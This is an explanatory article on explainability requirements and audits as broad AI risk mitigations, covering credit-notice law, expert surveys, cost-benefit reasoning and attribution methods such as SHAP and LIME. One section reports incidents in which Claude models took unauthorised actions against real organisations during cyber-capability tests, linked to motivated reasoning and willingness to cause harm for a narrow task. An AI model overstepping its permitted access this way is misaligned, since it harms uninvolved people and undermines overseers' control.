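# Explainability Requirements and Regular Audits as General-Purpose Mitigations of AI Risk

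## What explainability requirements and audits are

Explainability requirements and regular audits are two measures for reducing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). An explainability requirement is a rule that a specified audience must be able to get an explanation of what an AI system does. The rule can be part of a law, a technical standard or an organisation's own policy. An audit is an examination of a system, or of the organisation responsible for it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Policymakers and researchers recommend both measures for dangers as different as unfair lending and the loss of control over a powerful model, often before anyone knows which danger will materialise.

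A general-purpose mitigation is a measure that people adopt because they expect it to reduce many different AI risks. "General-purpose" here describes the measure and does not imply that the AI is "general-purpose AI", the usual name for models that can do many kinds of task. A program that only scores loan applications is as good a candidate for explanation and audit as a chatbot.

### One refusal, two questions

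Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan, and the bank turns her down because a scoring program gives her a score below the pass mark. She will probably want to know why, and an explanation should tell her. She may also wonder whether the program treats people properly, for example whether its scores are accurate or whether it gives women lower scores than men with the same finances. Somebody has to audit the program to find that out.

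Explainability requirements and audits can't replace each other. The bank could truthfully tell her that her score suffered because of how long she has lived at her address, and she still wouldn't know how many other people the program turns away or who they are. An auditor could review ten thousand past decisions and find nothing wrong with the overall pattern without telling her why she was turned away.

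The AI model is the mathematical function, fitted to past data, that turns inputs such as income and length of residence into an output, in her case a score. The AI system is everything the bank runs: the model, the software that supplies it with data, the pass mark and the letter she receives. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The distinction between model and system matters because a good model can be part of a system with a badly chosen pass mark. The organisation that builds a system is its developer, and the organisation that uses it on or for other people is its deployer. They are often different companies, so a full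 answer to the applicant may need both the developer's knowledge of how the model works and the bank's knowledge of what happened to her.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) adapts its definitions of "risk" and "mitigation" from the Society for Risk Analysis. An AI risk is the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence arising from the development, deployment or use of AI, and a mitigation is an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Read strictly, this is a demanding test for explainability requirements and audits, because neither a letter of reasons nor an audit report reduces risk by itself. The letter reduces risk if the applicant spots an error in her file and has it corrected, or if the bank takes more care over the factors it uses because it knows it will have to give reasons. An audit report likewise has to lead to corrections or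 greater care.

### What counts as an explanation

In everyday speech almost any clarifying information can be an explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, wanted something narrower that courts and engineers could both use. For this group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, an explanation is a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker took a particular set of inputs and reached a particular conclusion. It should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced the result, which means answering at least one of three questions:

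- What were the main factors in the decision? For the applicant, perhaps her existing debts and her length of residence. A list like this lets an outsider check that the bank considered what it had to consider and left out what it must not use.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? She might have got the loan with two more years at the same address.
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different ones the same? Her neighbour, on the same income, may have got a loan last month.

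This definition covers single decisions. "Explanation" can also mean an account of how a system works in general, and AI policy uses the word in both senses.

American credit law has had an explainability requirement for about half a century. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that turns down a completed application has 30 days to notify the applicant and either give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The rule and its official commentary appear in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency. The lender may not just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. It must give the principal reasons, and these must describe factors it actually considered or scored. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence"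 without saying that she had lived there for too short a time. She therefore learns the main factors but not what change would have got her the loan or why another applicant did better.

One reason to stop there is that explaining decisions takes time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, but would also see fewer patients. They find that society tends to demand an explanation when a decision affects somebody other than the decision-maker, when it would be useful to know that the decision was wrong, and when there is reason to suspect an error. The refused applicant easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder for her because she sees only her own case, but an audit can help by producing statistics across many cases. In some areas of US law, including employment and housing, statistics showing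 that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender are enough to shift the burden of explanation onto the decision-maker.

### Transparency, interpretability and justification

Explainability is often confused with transparency and interpretability. Transparency means publishing facts about a system, such as that a bank uses a scoring model, where the data came from, and how often the model errs. A bank could publish all of this without ever explaining why it refused a particular applicant. Machine learning researchers mostly use "interpretability" to mean either the property of being simple enough for a person to follow directly or the study of a model's internal workings.

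Official usage is less settled than these definitions suggest. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST's draft taxonomy of AI risk (2021) instead tied transparency to whether an output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, and interpretability to whether a person can use the output to make a meaningful decision. A requirement that a system be "interpretable" may therefore mean quite different things, depending on who wrote it and when.

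Of the three, justification is the most important to distinguish from explanation. An explanation gives the reasons that actually produced a decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision was right. A lender can explain a refusal without justifying it. Under the commentary to Regulation B, for example, if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for refusing her credit, the lender must tell her so, even though she may see no connection between an old car and an unpaid debt.

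Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually cross this gap by intuition, without noticing. They hear that debts counted against an applicant, find that sensible, and conclude that the decision was sound. But organisations often value machine learning because it finds statistical relationships that defy intuition, and people can't judge those relationships this way. Selbst and Barocas would have people ask how the developers built the model and why they made its rules as they are, which is more like an auditor's work than a letter to an applicant. Babic and Cohen (2024) oppose the growing consensus that AI must be explainable. In their view, the prevailing methods often cannot reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision, let alone support a moral or legal judgement about it. Better methods could partly answer their objection,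 but even a perfect method would leave a gap between explaining a decision and justifying it.

### What counts as an audit

An audit needs criteria and a conclusion, which distinguish it from several similar activities. A one-off test, such as running a thousand old applications through the model and counting the errors, produces a measurement that an auditor must then judge against a standard. A developer's own evaluation may use the same tests, but the people reporting the result have a stake in it. Internal audit departments, which many large organisations have, fall somewhere in between. Continuous monitoring checks a running system for signs of trouble, whereas an auditor comes at intervals and can examine things that monitoring software does not track, such as how the bank handles complaints.

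Some sources make these distinctions differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most capable models, defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of those developers' claims about safety and security, together with ongoing evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition also requires access to non-public information. It therefore includes some monitoring but excludes experiments that an outsider runs using only a public chatbot. Other writers use the word "audit" much more loosely.

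### How the pair entered AI policy

Credit notices gave AI policy a model for explanations, and financial audits gave it a model for audits. In a financial audit, an outside accountant checks a firm's books against accounting standards and signs an opinion that investors can rely on without seeing the books. Outsiders are in a similar position with AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how these companies build, evaluate and safeguard their systems, and it looks for lessons in industries with mature outside assurance.

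By 2017, explanation and audit appeared together in lists of principles for algorithms. That year the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, approved seven such principles, which it later sent to NIST with its *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). Under "Explanation", the ACM encourages institutions to explain both the procedure an algorithm follows and the specific decisions it makes. Under "Auditability", it asks them to record models, data and decisions so that these can be audited when someone suspects harm. Testing and accountability are separate principles, and under the latter the ACM holds institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions even where a detailed explanation is not feasible. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues also pair explainability with auditability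 in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, but they want audits to be more open. Interested third parties should be able to probe a system through documentation, a technical interface and permissive terms of use, whether or not anyone suspects harm.

Requiring a system to be auditable is weaker than requiring an audit. A bank that keeps good records has an auditable system even if no one ever audits it, and none of these early principles requires audits at regular intervals.

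The intergovernmental texts have the same gap. The OECD recommendation, which member countries adopted in May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI and is not legally binding. Under its current wording, revised in 2023 and 2024, those who build or operate AI should give people plain information about the factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", and should enable anyone adversely affected to challenge that output. For accountability, the OECD asks for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, and for ongoing risk management, but it does not explicitly require anyone to commission an audit.

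NIST followed in 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that is now under revision. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "explainable and interpretable" and "accountable and transparent". According to NIST, explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor and can be documented and audited more thoroughly, which is a practical reason to treat explainability and audits together. The ACM (2022) issued a new list of nine principles that still includes both explainability and auditability, and now pairs auditability with "contestability", the ability to dispute a decision.

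These texts mostly make recommendations, but credit law showed how much further a binding requirement could go. In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they may not use complex algorithms for credit decisions if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as the ABA Banking Journal reported in *CFPB to lenders* (2022). On that reading, a duty to explain also limits which models a lender may choose. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons.

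### How often people propose them

The best count of proposed measures comes from Saeri and colleagues, most of whom are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland. They extracted 831 distinct mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents dated 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and one bill. They sorted the mitigations into four categories with 23 subcategories, the largest of which was testing and auditing. The table gives the figures relevant to explanation and audit, with a few others for comparison.

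| Subcategory | Mitigations | Share of 831 | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 15% | 13 |
| Risk disclosure | 44 | 5% | 11 |
| System documentation | 37 | 4% | 10 |
| Third-party system access | 19 | 2% | 7 |
| User rights and recourse | 19 | 2% | 5 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 1% | 5 |

Transparency mitigations are also common. The category "transparency and accountability", which covers disclosure, documentation and outside access, has 171 mitigations, or 21 per cent, and every document contributes to it. The kind of explanation that matters to the loan applicant is much less common. Requests for explanations fall under "user rights and recourse", along with complaints and appeals, and the whole subcategory has 19 entries from five documents.

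That low figure partly reflects the choice of documents, which deal mainly with organisations that develop or deploy the most capable AI systems. Saeri and colleagues note that the documents pay comparatively little attention to users and affected communities. A sample of consumer credit rules would have produced a much higher figure.

The high figure for auditing also needs some discounting, because the label covers more than audits. An earlier version of the scan, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), includes internal and external audits, benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). How many of the 127 mitigations are audits is unknown. The counts also depend heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. Two government documents, NIST's profile for generative AI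 and a British paper on frontier AI safety, supply 373 of the 831 mitigations, about 45 per cent. The number of documents that mention a category is a safer guide, and testing and auditing still ranks near the top, appearing in 12 of 13.

How often a mitigation appears in the scan does not indicate how important it is, according to both versions. Model alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human values and intentions, accounts for only nine entries, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls it fundamental to preventing catastrophe. The researchers did not measure whether any of the mitigations work. They found that many of the 831 mitigations name no risk, and that four of the 13 documents link none of their measures to particular risks. People who recommend an audit without naming a risk may believe it helps against every danger, or they may not have considered which dangers it helps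 against.

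## Why both are recommended whatever the risk

People who recommend explainability requirements and audits without naming a risk are relying on an argument that they rarely spell out. It has five premises:

1. Many of the harms that AI causes come from faults that outsiders cannot see.
2. Explanations and audits expose such faults, or make developers and deployers more careful because they might.
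3. Somebody corrects the faults that come to light.
4. Neither measure requires anyone to name the fault in advance.
5. Both measures cost little beside the harm they prevent.

If all five premises are true, a government can adopt both measures today and expect them to help with whatever goes wrong later. Each premise holds better for some risks than for others, so the argument is stronger for the risks of credit scoring, for example, than for mass unemployment.

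### Objections to the premises

Hidden faults explain some harms. If the bank's program confuses the loan applicant with a stranger who has unpaid debts, she sees only the refusal. But much of what people fear from AI doesn't come from a hidden fault. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which specialists estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks by 2030. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the average estimate was 12 per cent for environmental harm and 11 per cent each for concentration of power and for inequality and unemployment. Respondents largely blamed economic and political forces, such as the advantages of scale in computing. A model can put people out of work because it works well, and explaining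 its outputs won't bring their jobs back. Defenders of the argument can reply that "many" harms doesn't mean all, and that an auditor can examine a company's decisions as well as its software. These replies save the premise but weaken the claim that the measures work whatever the risk.

Explanations and audits may also fail to expose faults. An explanation may misdescribe what produced the output, and an auditor may look in the wrong place or see only what the auditee chooses to show. Some of the experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that auditors have no standard methods for evaluating models and may miss biases or slowly developing risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether a developer's staff still understand the research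 that AI does for them, acknowledges that audits may be superficial. To prevent this, it recommends qualified auditors, deep access and short notice, so that staff have to keep up their understanding all the time.

Audits can also deter carelessness, even if they often miss faults. Suppose the bank would save $1 million by ignoring a fault. If it believes there is a one-in-ten chance that an auditor will find the fault and a $20 million penalty will follow, the expected penalty is $2 million, so the bank has a reason to fix the fault now. This works only for faults that the bank knows about or could find, and only if it believes the penalty would be imposed.

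The premise about correction is perhaps the weakest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer that delays a product to fix a fault bears the cost itself, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people. The people most exposed to the harm usually can't fix it. Respondents rated members of the public affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, but as only minimally or moderately responsible for dealing with most of them. A company may also prefer not to know about a risk. At a workshop held by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in connection with *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, participants worried that records of a risk the company had identified could be used against it in court. A company may also blame an individual engineer and leave the underlying problem unfixed, which *Comprehension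 Audits* calls scapegoating.

The usual reply is that regulators can require companies to correct problems, or that publicity can hurt companies that don't. Managers also have their own reasons to want to understand what their company is building. These are reasons to expect some correction, but we can't tell from them how much.

The claim that nobody has to name the fault in advance is easier to defend for explanations than for audits. A letter of reasons can alert the applicant to an error in her file that no one was looking for. An audit needs criteria, which already define roughly what would count as a fault. An auditor comparing men's and women's scores may never notice that the bank stores its passwords carelessly. Broad criteria help ("the company knows who can change the model"), as does open-ended testing such as red teaming. But they lead to vaguer conclusions, since it is hard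 to tell when an open-ended search has been thorough enough.

Audits and explanations take money and staff time, and publishing findings can reveal trade secrets or information that helps an attacker. An audit may also do net harm if it is done badly and leads people to trust a system more than they would have trusted an unaudited one. The two surveys about particular measures, by Schuett and colleagues and by Uuk and colleagues, did not compare these drawbacks with the benefits, so the claim that the drawbacks are modest remains mostly an assumption. That assumption is reasonable where the possible harm is very large, but an annual outside audit of a program that recommends songs would probably waste money.

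### The evidence dilemma

A measure that works without first identifying a specific risk is most attractive when people disagree about which risk to prepare for, as they do now. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked respondents to pick the three risks that concerned them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 27 per cent of answers.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes so quickly that a government may entrench ineffective rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. According to the report, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind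 them, and public bodies get powers to check their claims.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why evidence can be worth paying for. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it will do $100 million of harm. A strict rule would prevent all that harm but cost $40 million whether or not the danger was real.

- With no further evidence, the regulator should do nothing. The expected harm is 0.3 × $100 million = $30 million, which is less than the cost of the rule.
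- If an audit could settle the question first, the regulator would impose the rule only if the danger was real. The expected cost would then be 0.3 × $40 million = $12 million.

The audit is therefore worth up to $18 million. It prevents no harm by itself, so its value comes entirely from the chance that it will change the regulator's decision. A fallible audit is worth less, and an audit is worth nothing if it reports after the harm has happened or if the regulator would ignore it. A government can also call for more evidence just to put off a decision it doesn't want to make.

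This reasoning supports audits better than it supports explanations of single decisions. A letter explaining a decision to one applicant adds almost nothing to what a regulator knows unless somebody collects thousands of these letters and looks for patterns. Audits and company disclosures are more useful for policy, but only if competent people are available to check them. Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems.

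### How far the benefit varies

For a particular danger, the premises about faults, exposure and correction give a rough formula. The share of harm a measure prevents equals the share due to faults it can reveal, times the chance of finding those faults, times the chance that somebody then corrects them. The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Danger | Share of harm due to visible faults | Chance of finding them | Chance of correction | Share of harm prevented |
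|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased lending | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Misuse of a correctly working chatbot | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With these numbers, if biased lending would wrongly deny loans to 1,000 people, the measure would spare 270 of them. If criminals would use the chatbot to defraud 1,000 people, it would spare 50. The measure would therefore spare more than five times as many people from biased lending as from fraud.

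The formula also shows where improvement would help. In the lending example, making correction certain would double the benefit from 0.27 to 0.54, while making every source of bias visible would raise it only to 0.30. In the chatbot example, perfect detection and correction would prevent at most a fifth of the harm. The rest comes from people misusing a chatbot that works as intended, and a government would need other measures, such as policing, to reduce it.

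Preventing a small share of a large harm can save more than preventing a large share of a small one. For example, preventing 5 per cent of a $100 million harm saves $5 million, while preventing 27 per cent of a $10 million harm saves $2.7 million. This is a fair defence of recommending audits even where they work poorly. The formula leaves out deterrence, which would raise the benefit, and false reassurance, which would lower it. It also assumes that correcting a fault removes all the harm it was causing.

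### Four test cases

Audits and explainability requirements could both help with a biased credit score. An auditor can compare scores across thousands of applicants and find that women get lower scores than men with the same finances. An explanation of how the model works can then help the bank find the factor responsible. Letters explaining decisions to individual applicants are less useful for detecting the bias, but they may prompt a complaint that leads to an audit.

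**Theft of a model.** A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the model elsewhere and perhaps strip out its safeguards. Explaining the model's outputs does not prevent this. An audit could help, but only if it covers the developer's security as well as the model's behavior, for example by checking who can copy the weights and whether one employee can do it alone. This is a reason for the wide scope of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers both security and safety. Even a good security audit only checks protections that the company has to build and pay for separately.

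**Deliberate misuse.** Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter written as if from a bank, then sends it to pensioners. The chatbot has worked correctly, and a perfect explanation of its output would reveal little more than the user's request. An auditor could check whether the developer looks for suspicious patterns of use and closes fraudsters' accounts, but could not reasonably ask the developer to remove the chatbot's ability to write polite letters.

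When the risk is misuse to make weapons, however, a developer can treat the dangerous ability itself as a fault and restrict it before release. If that raised the share of harm due to visible faults from 0.2 to 0.8, and the other illustrative numbers stayed the same, the share of harm prevented would rise from 0.05 to 0.20. How well audits work against misuse therefore depends a good deal on how their criteria define a fault.

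Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released models.

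An audit of the testing arrangements could have prevented this. If it had covered the partner's systems as well as Anthropic's own, an auditor might have checked whether the supposedly sealed environment could reach the internet. An explainability requirement would not have closed the connection, but it might have helped people understand afterwards why the models carried on. Even then, the reasons a model writes down aren't always the ones that drove its behaviour.

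The search for incidents also provides some evidence that outside scrutiny exposes faults. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did, and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while assembling material for an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This is only one example, and it comes from the company's own account, but supporters of audits hope for this kind of discovery.

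The same incidents give less support to the premise about correction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's testing and behaviour, but finding and publishing the faults had not been enough to get rid of them.

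A separate incident shows that what an audit finds depends on the auditor's criteria. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This time the testers had given the model internet access deliberately, which was then their standard practice. An auditor who checked only whether the set-up matched its design would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to ask whether the design was safe. The institute has since changed its practice.

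Both sets of incidents also suggest that these measures can have real drawbacks. The tests were meant to reduce risk, but they affected people who had no part in them.

### What experts say

The most quoted figure in favour of audits comes from a survey by Schuett and colleagues about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In April and May 2023 they asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what these companies should do, and 51 replied. Ninety-eight per cent agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the companies should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them.

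That result is less striking than it sounds, because respondents agreed with nearly everything. Agreement averaged 85 per cent across the statements, and six others also reached 98 per cent. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed, since the statements didn't specify how or when a company should do each thing. Respondents still favoured some measures over others. On a scale from −2 to 2, third-party model audits averaged 1.8, while third-party audits of a company's governance averaged 1.3 and letting rival companies examine a model averaged 0.7. The support came partly from people who could face audits themselves, since about half of the respondents worked at the AI companies. On average, they were more favourable to the 50 statements than respondents from academia or civil society.

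Uuk and colleagues tested generality more directly. They invited 303 experts and got 76 complete responses. Each respondent judged whether 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk from the largest general-purpose models. Agreement that third-party audits before deployment would be effective varied by risk:

- 87 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- 79 per cent for disruption of critical sectors, such as digital infrastructure
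- 79 per cent for harmful bias and discrimination
- 62 per cent for harm to democratic processes

Most respondents thought audits would help with each of the four risks, which supports the claim that audits are a general-purpose mitigation. The smallest majority was for harm to democracy, which is often hard to trace to a fault in a particular model. Audits were also the most common choice when respondents picked the ten measures they thought would work best together, with 64 per cent including them.

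These ratings describe audits under ideal conditions. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each measure was required by law, carried out well by companies and supervised by a capable regulator. Critics of audits doubt much of this. All 76 respondents rated all four risks, but only 14 specialised in discrimination and bias, so the figure for bias comes mostly from people in other fields. People from industry made up 17 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of respondents.

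The two surveys are also not fully independent. Dreksler is an author of both, the later survey took many of its measures from the earlier one, and at least three people appear on both published lists of respondents. Some of the agreement may reflect a fairly small community reading and citing the same work.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the newest of the three studies, is much larger than the others but has less detail on particular measures. It used the Delphi method, in which respondents see the group's answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated each risk twice, first assuming that existing practices continued and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address it. Expected severity was lower for all 24 risks in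 the second scenario, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The estimated chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, for example, fell by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent.

This suggests that experts expect ordinary precautions to help against every risk on the list without removing any of them. But the researchers deliberately left the precautions vague, so different respondents may have imagined different policies. The researchers also did not ask which mitigations work, and we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement, if any, respondents expected from explanations or audits.

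Agreement among selected experts can show that a proposal has no flaw obvious to people in the field and enough support to be worth developing in detail. It can also roughly rank the proposals on a list. It can't show that a measure has reduced any harm, because respondents are only predicting results. Uuk and colleagues add that they didn't ask respondents to weigh a measure's costs or side effects, so an expert who thinks it would work may still not want anyone to adopt it.

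None of the three studies covered explainability requirements, which are missing from both the 50 statements and the 27 measures, so they don't show whether experts rate explainability as highly as audits. The nearest item is probably advanced access for vetted outside researchers, which can include inspecting a model's internals. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 80 per cent of respondents thought this would be effective against bias. Such access would help researchers study a model, but it wouldn't entitle a refused applicant to a reason. The survey questions on audits were also about audits before a model's release, so even the 98 per cent figure doesn't show support for repeating them at regular intervals.

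## Explaining the decision of a scoring model

An explanation can expose a fault in a scoring model only if it accurately describes the model. The three main ways to explain a decision are to divide the lost points among the facts in the applicant's file, to name a change that would have reversed the decision, and to build a model simple enough to read directly. A small invented model can show how each works.

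Every applicant starts with 700 points. The model takes off 60 for a missed payment, 20 for a short address history and a further 40 if both apply. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 620.

| Applicant's file | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 700 | 700 | Approved |
| Short address history only | 700 − 20 | 680 | Approved |
| Missed payment only | 700 − 60 | 640 | Approved |
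| Both faults | 700 − 60 − 20 − 40 | 580 | Refused |

The woman who wants the car loan has both faults, so she scores 580 and the bank turns her down. Her score is hard to explain because the extra 40 points come from the two faults together.

### Faithfulness, stability and simplicity

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, sort the properties of explanations into three groups. Their labels differ slightly, but the ideas are these:

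- Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what in fact produced the output. A letter blaming the applicant's income would be unfaithful, because this model doesn't use income. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would be accurate as far as it went, but incomplete.
- Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes in ways that hardly matter. If her neighbour has the same two faults and earns a dollar more, he should get the same reasons.
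- Simplicity is how little the reader has to take in, which usually means few factors and not much detail about each.

These properties can conflict. A complete account of a model with two hundred inputs won't be simple. A faithful explanation may also have to be unstable. If the bank treats an address history under 24 months as short, applicants with 23 and 25 months need different explanations because the model treats them differently.

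### Dividing up the lost points

A feature is one of the inputs to a model, such as the length of an applicant's address history. A feature attribution gives each feature a share of the credit or blame for the score. The obvious way to find the shares is to add the faults to a clean file one at a time and see how many points each one costs, but the answer depends on the order:

- If the missed payment comes first, the score goes from 700 to 640 and then to 580. Each fault costs 60 points.
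- If the short address history comes first, the score goes from 700 to 680 and then to 580. The address history costs 20 points and the missed payment costs 100.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players in a cooperative game might divide their winnings, average over all the possible orders. The missed payment gets (60 + 100) ÷ 2 = 80 points and the address history gets (60 + 20) ÷ 2 = 40. Together they account for the whole drop of 120. For a model with *n* features, the general formula for the share of feature *i* is:

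share of *i* = sum over every set *S* of other features of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have reference values, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

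*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a set of methods for estimating Shapley values for machine learning models. It also gave a reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing a score into a sum of shares, which is that only Shapley values have three properties at once. The shares add up to the right total, a missing feature gets no share, and if a change to the model leaves a feature's contribution the same or larger whatever the other inputs are, that feature's share doesn't fall.

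The proof assumes that someone has already decided what it means for a feature to be missing. Most models can't run without a value for address history, so the calculation substitutes values from a reference applicant or a reference group. The shares of 80 and 40 compare the woman with an applicant who has neither fault. Suppose the bank instead compares her with someone who also has a short address history and scores 680. They differ only in the missed payment, so it gets all 100 points of the difference and the address history gets 0. Against a group in which nine people in ten have neither fault and one in ten has a short address history, the average shares are 82 and 36. All three pairs of shares are exact Shapley values for the same person and model.

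Twenty features can be present or missing in more than a million combinations, so SHAP usually estimates each feature's share from a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, its general-purpose version, runs the model on the sampled combinations and calculates the shares by weighted linear regression. To simplify the calculation, it often assumes that the features are independent. It may then replace missing features with values that rarely if ever occur together, such as an age of 20 and thirty years at the same address.

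An older method, LIME, starts from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file by removing some of its features at random.
2. Run every copy through the model and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original file.
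4. Fit a linear formula with only a few features to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

If LIME weights the invented model's four possible files equally, it attributes 80 points to the missed payment and 40 to the address history, but its fitted formula gives the applicant 590 points instead of 580. If it uses only her own file and the two files with one fault removed, the figures become 100 and 60. These correctly predict what she would gain by removing either fault alone, but the formula would then give an applicant with a clean file 740 points instead of 700. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this kind of regression return Shapley values. In this example, those weights make the formula exact for the applicant's file (580) and the clean file (700) but allow errors for the other two.

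Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no linear formula will be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the applicant, and they suggest reporting how well the formula fits. LIME can also give different answers on different runs because it draws its copies at random. Sovrano and colleagues rate its stability 1 out of 5 and SHAP's 4. They also give SHAP full marks for leaving out only irrelevant features, at least when its values are computed exactly. These are expert judgements about how the methods compare, and the full marks look generous, because with the 100 and 0 split an exact calculation gives no share to a short address history that contributed to the applicant's loan refusal.

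### Naming a change that would have helped

The applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how to divide 120 points. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people this. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that led to a score and different values that would have led to another, with everything else unchanged. Ideally it describes the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that produces the result the person wants.

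The applicant has two such explanations. Without the missed payment she would have scored 680, and with a longer address history she would have scored 640. Either change alone would have got her the loan. She couldn't have learned this from the Shapley shares. If she took the address history's share of 40 to be the number of points she would gain by fixing it, she would expect to reach 620, the lowest passing score, when she would reach 640. If the bank gave her the split of 100 and 0, she would think her address history had made no difference.

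It isn't obvious which of the two changes is smaller, since each removes one fault. She can lengthen her address history by staying where she is, but she can't undo the missed payment. But if she paid on time and the lender recorded it wrongly, she most needs to hear about the missed payment. Wachter and colleagues recommend taking such circumstances into account and often giving people several counterfactuals.

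They also showed that the nearest counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and then asked what changes would bring each prediction to the average. The network predicted that one student, with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, would do slightly better than average. With ordinary geometric distance, the nearest counterfactual cut the student's grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. When the researchers adjusted the distance for how much each input normally varies, the nearest counterfactual left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 34.

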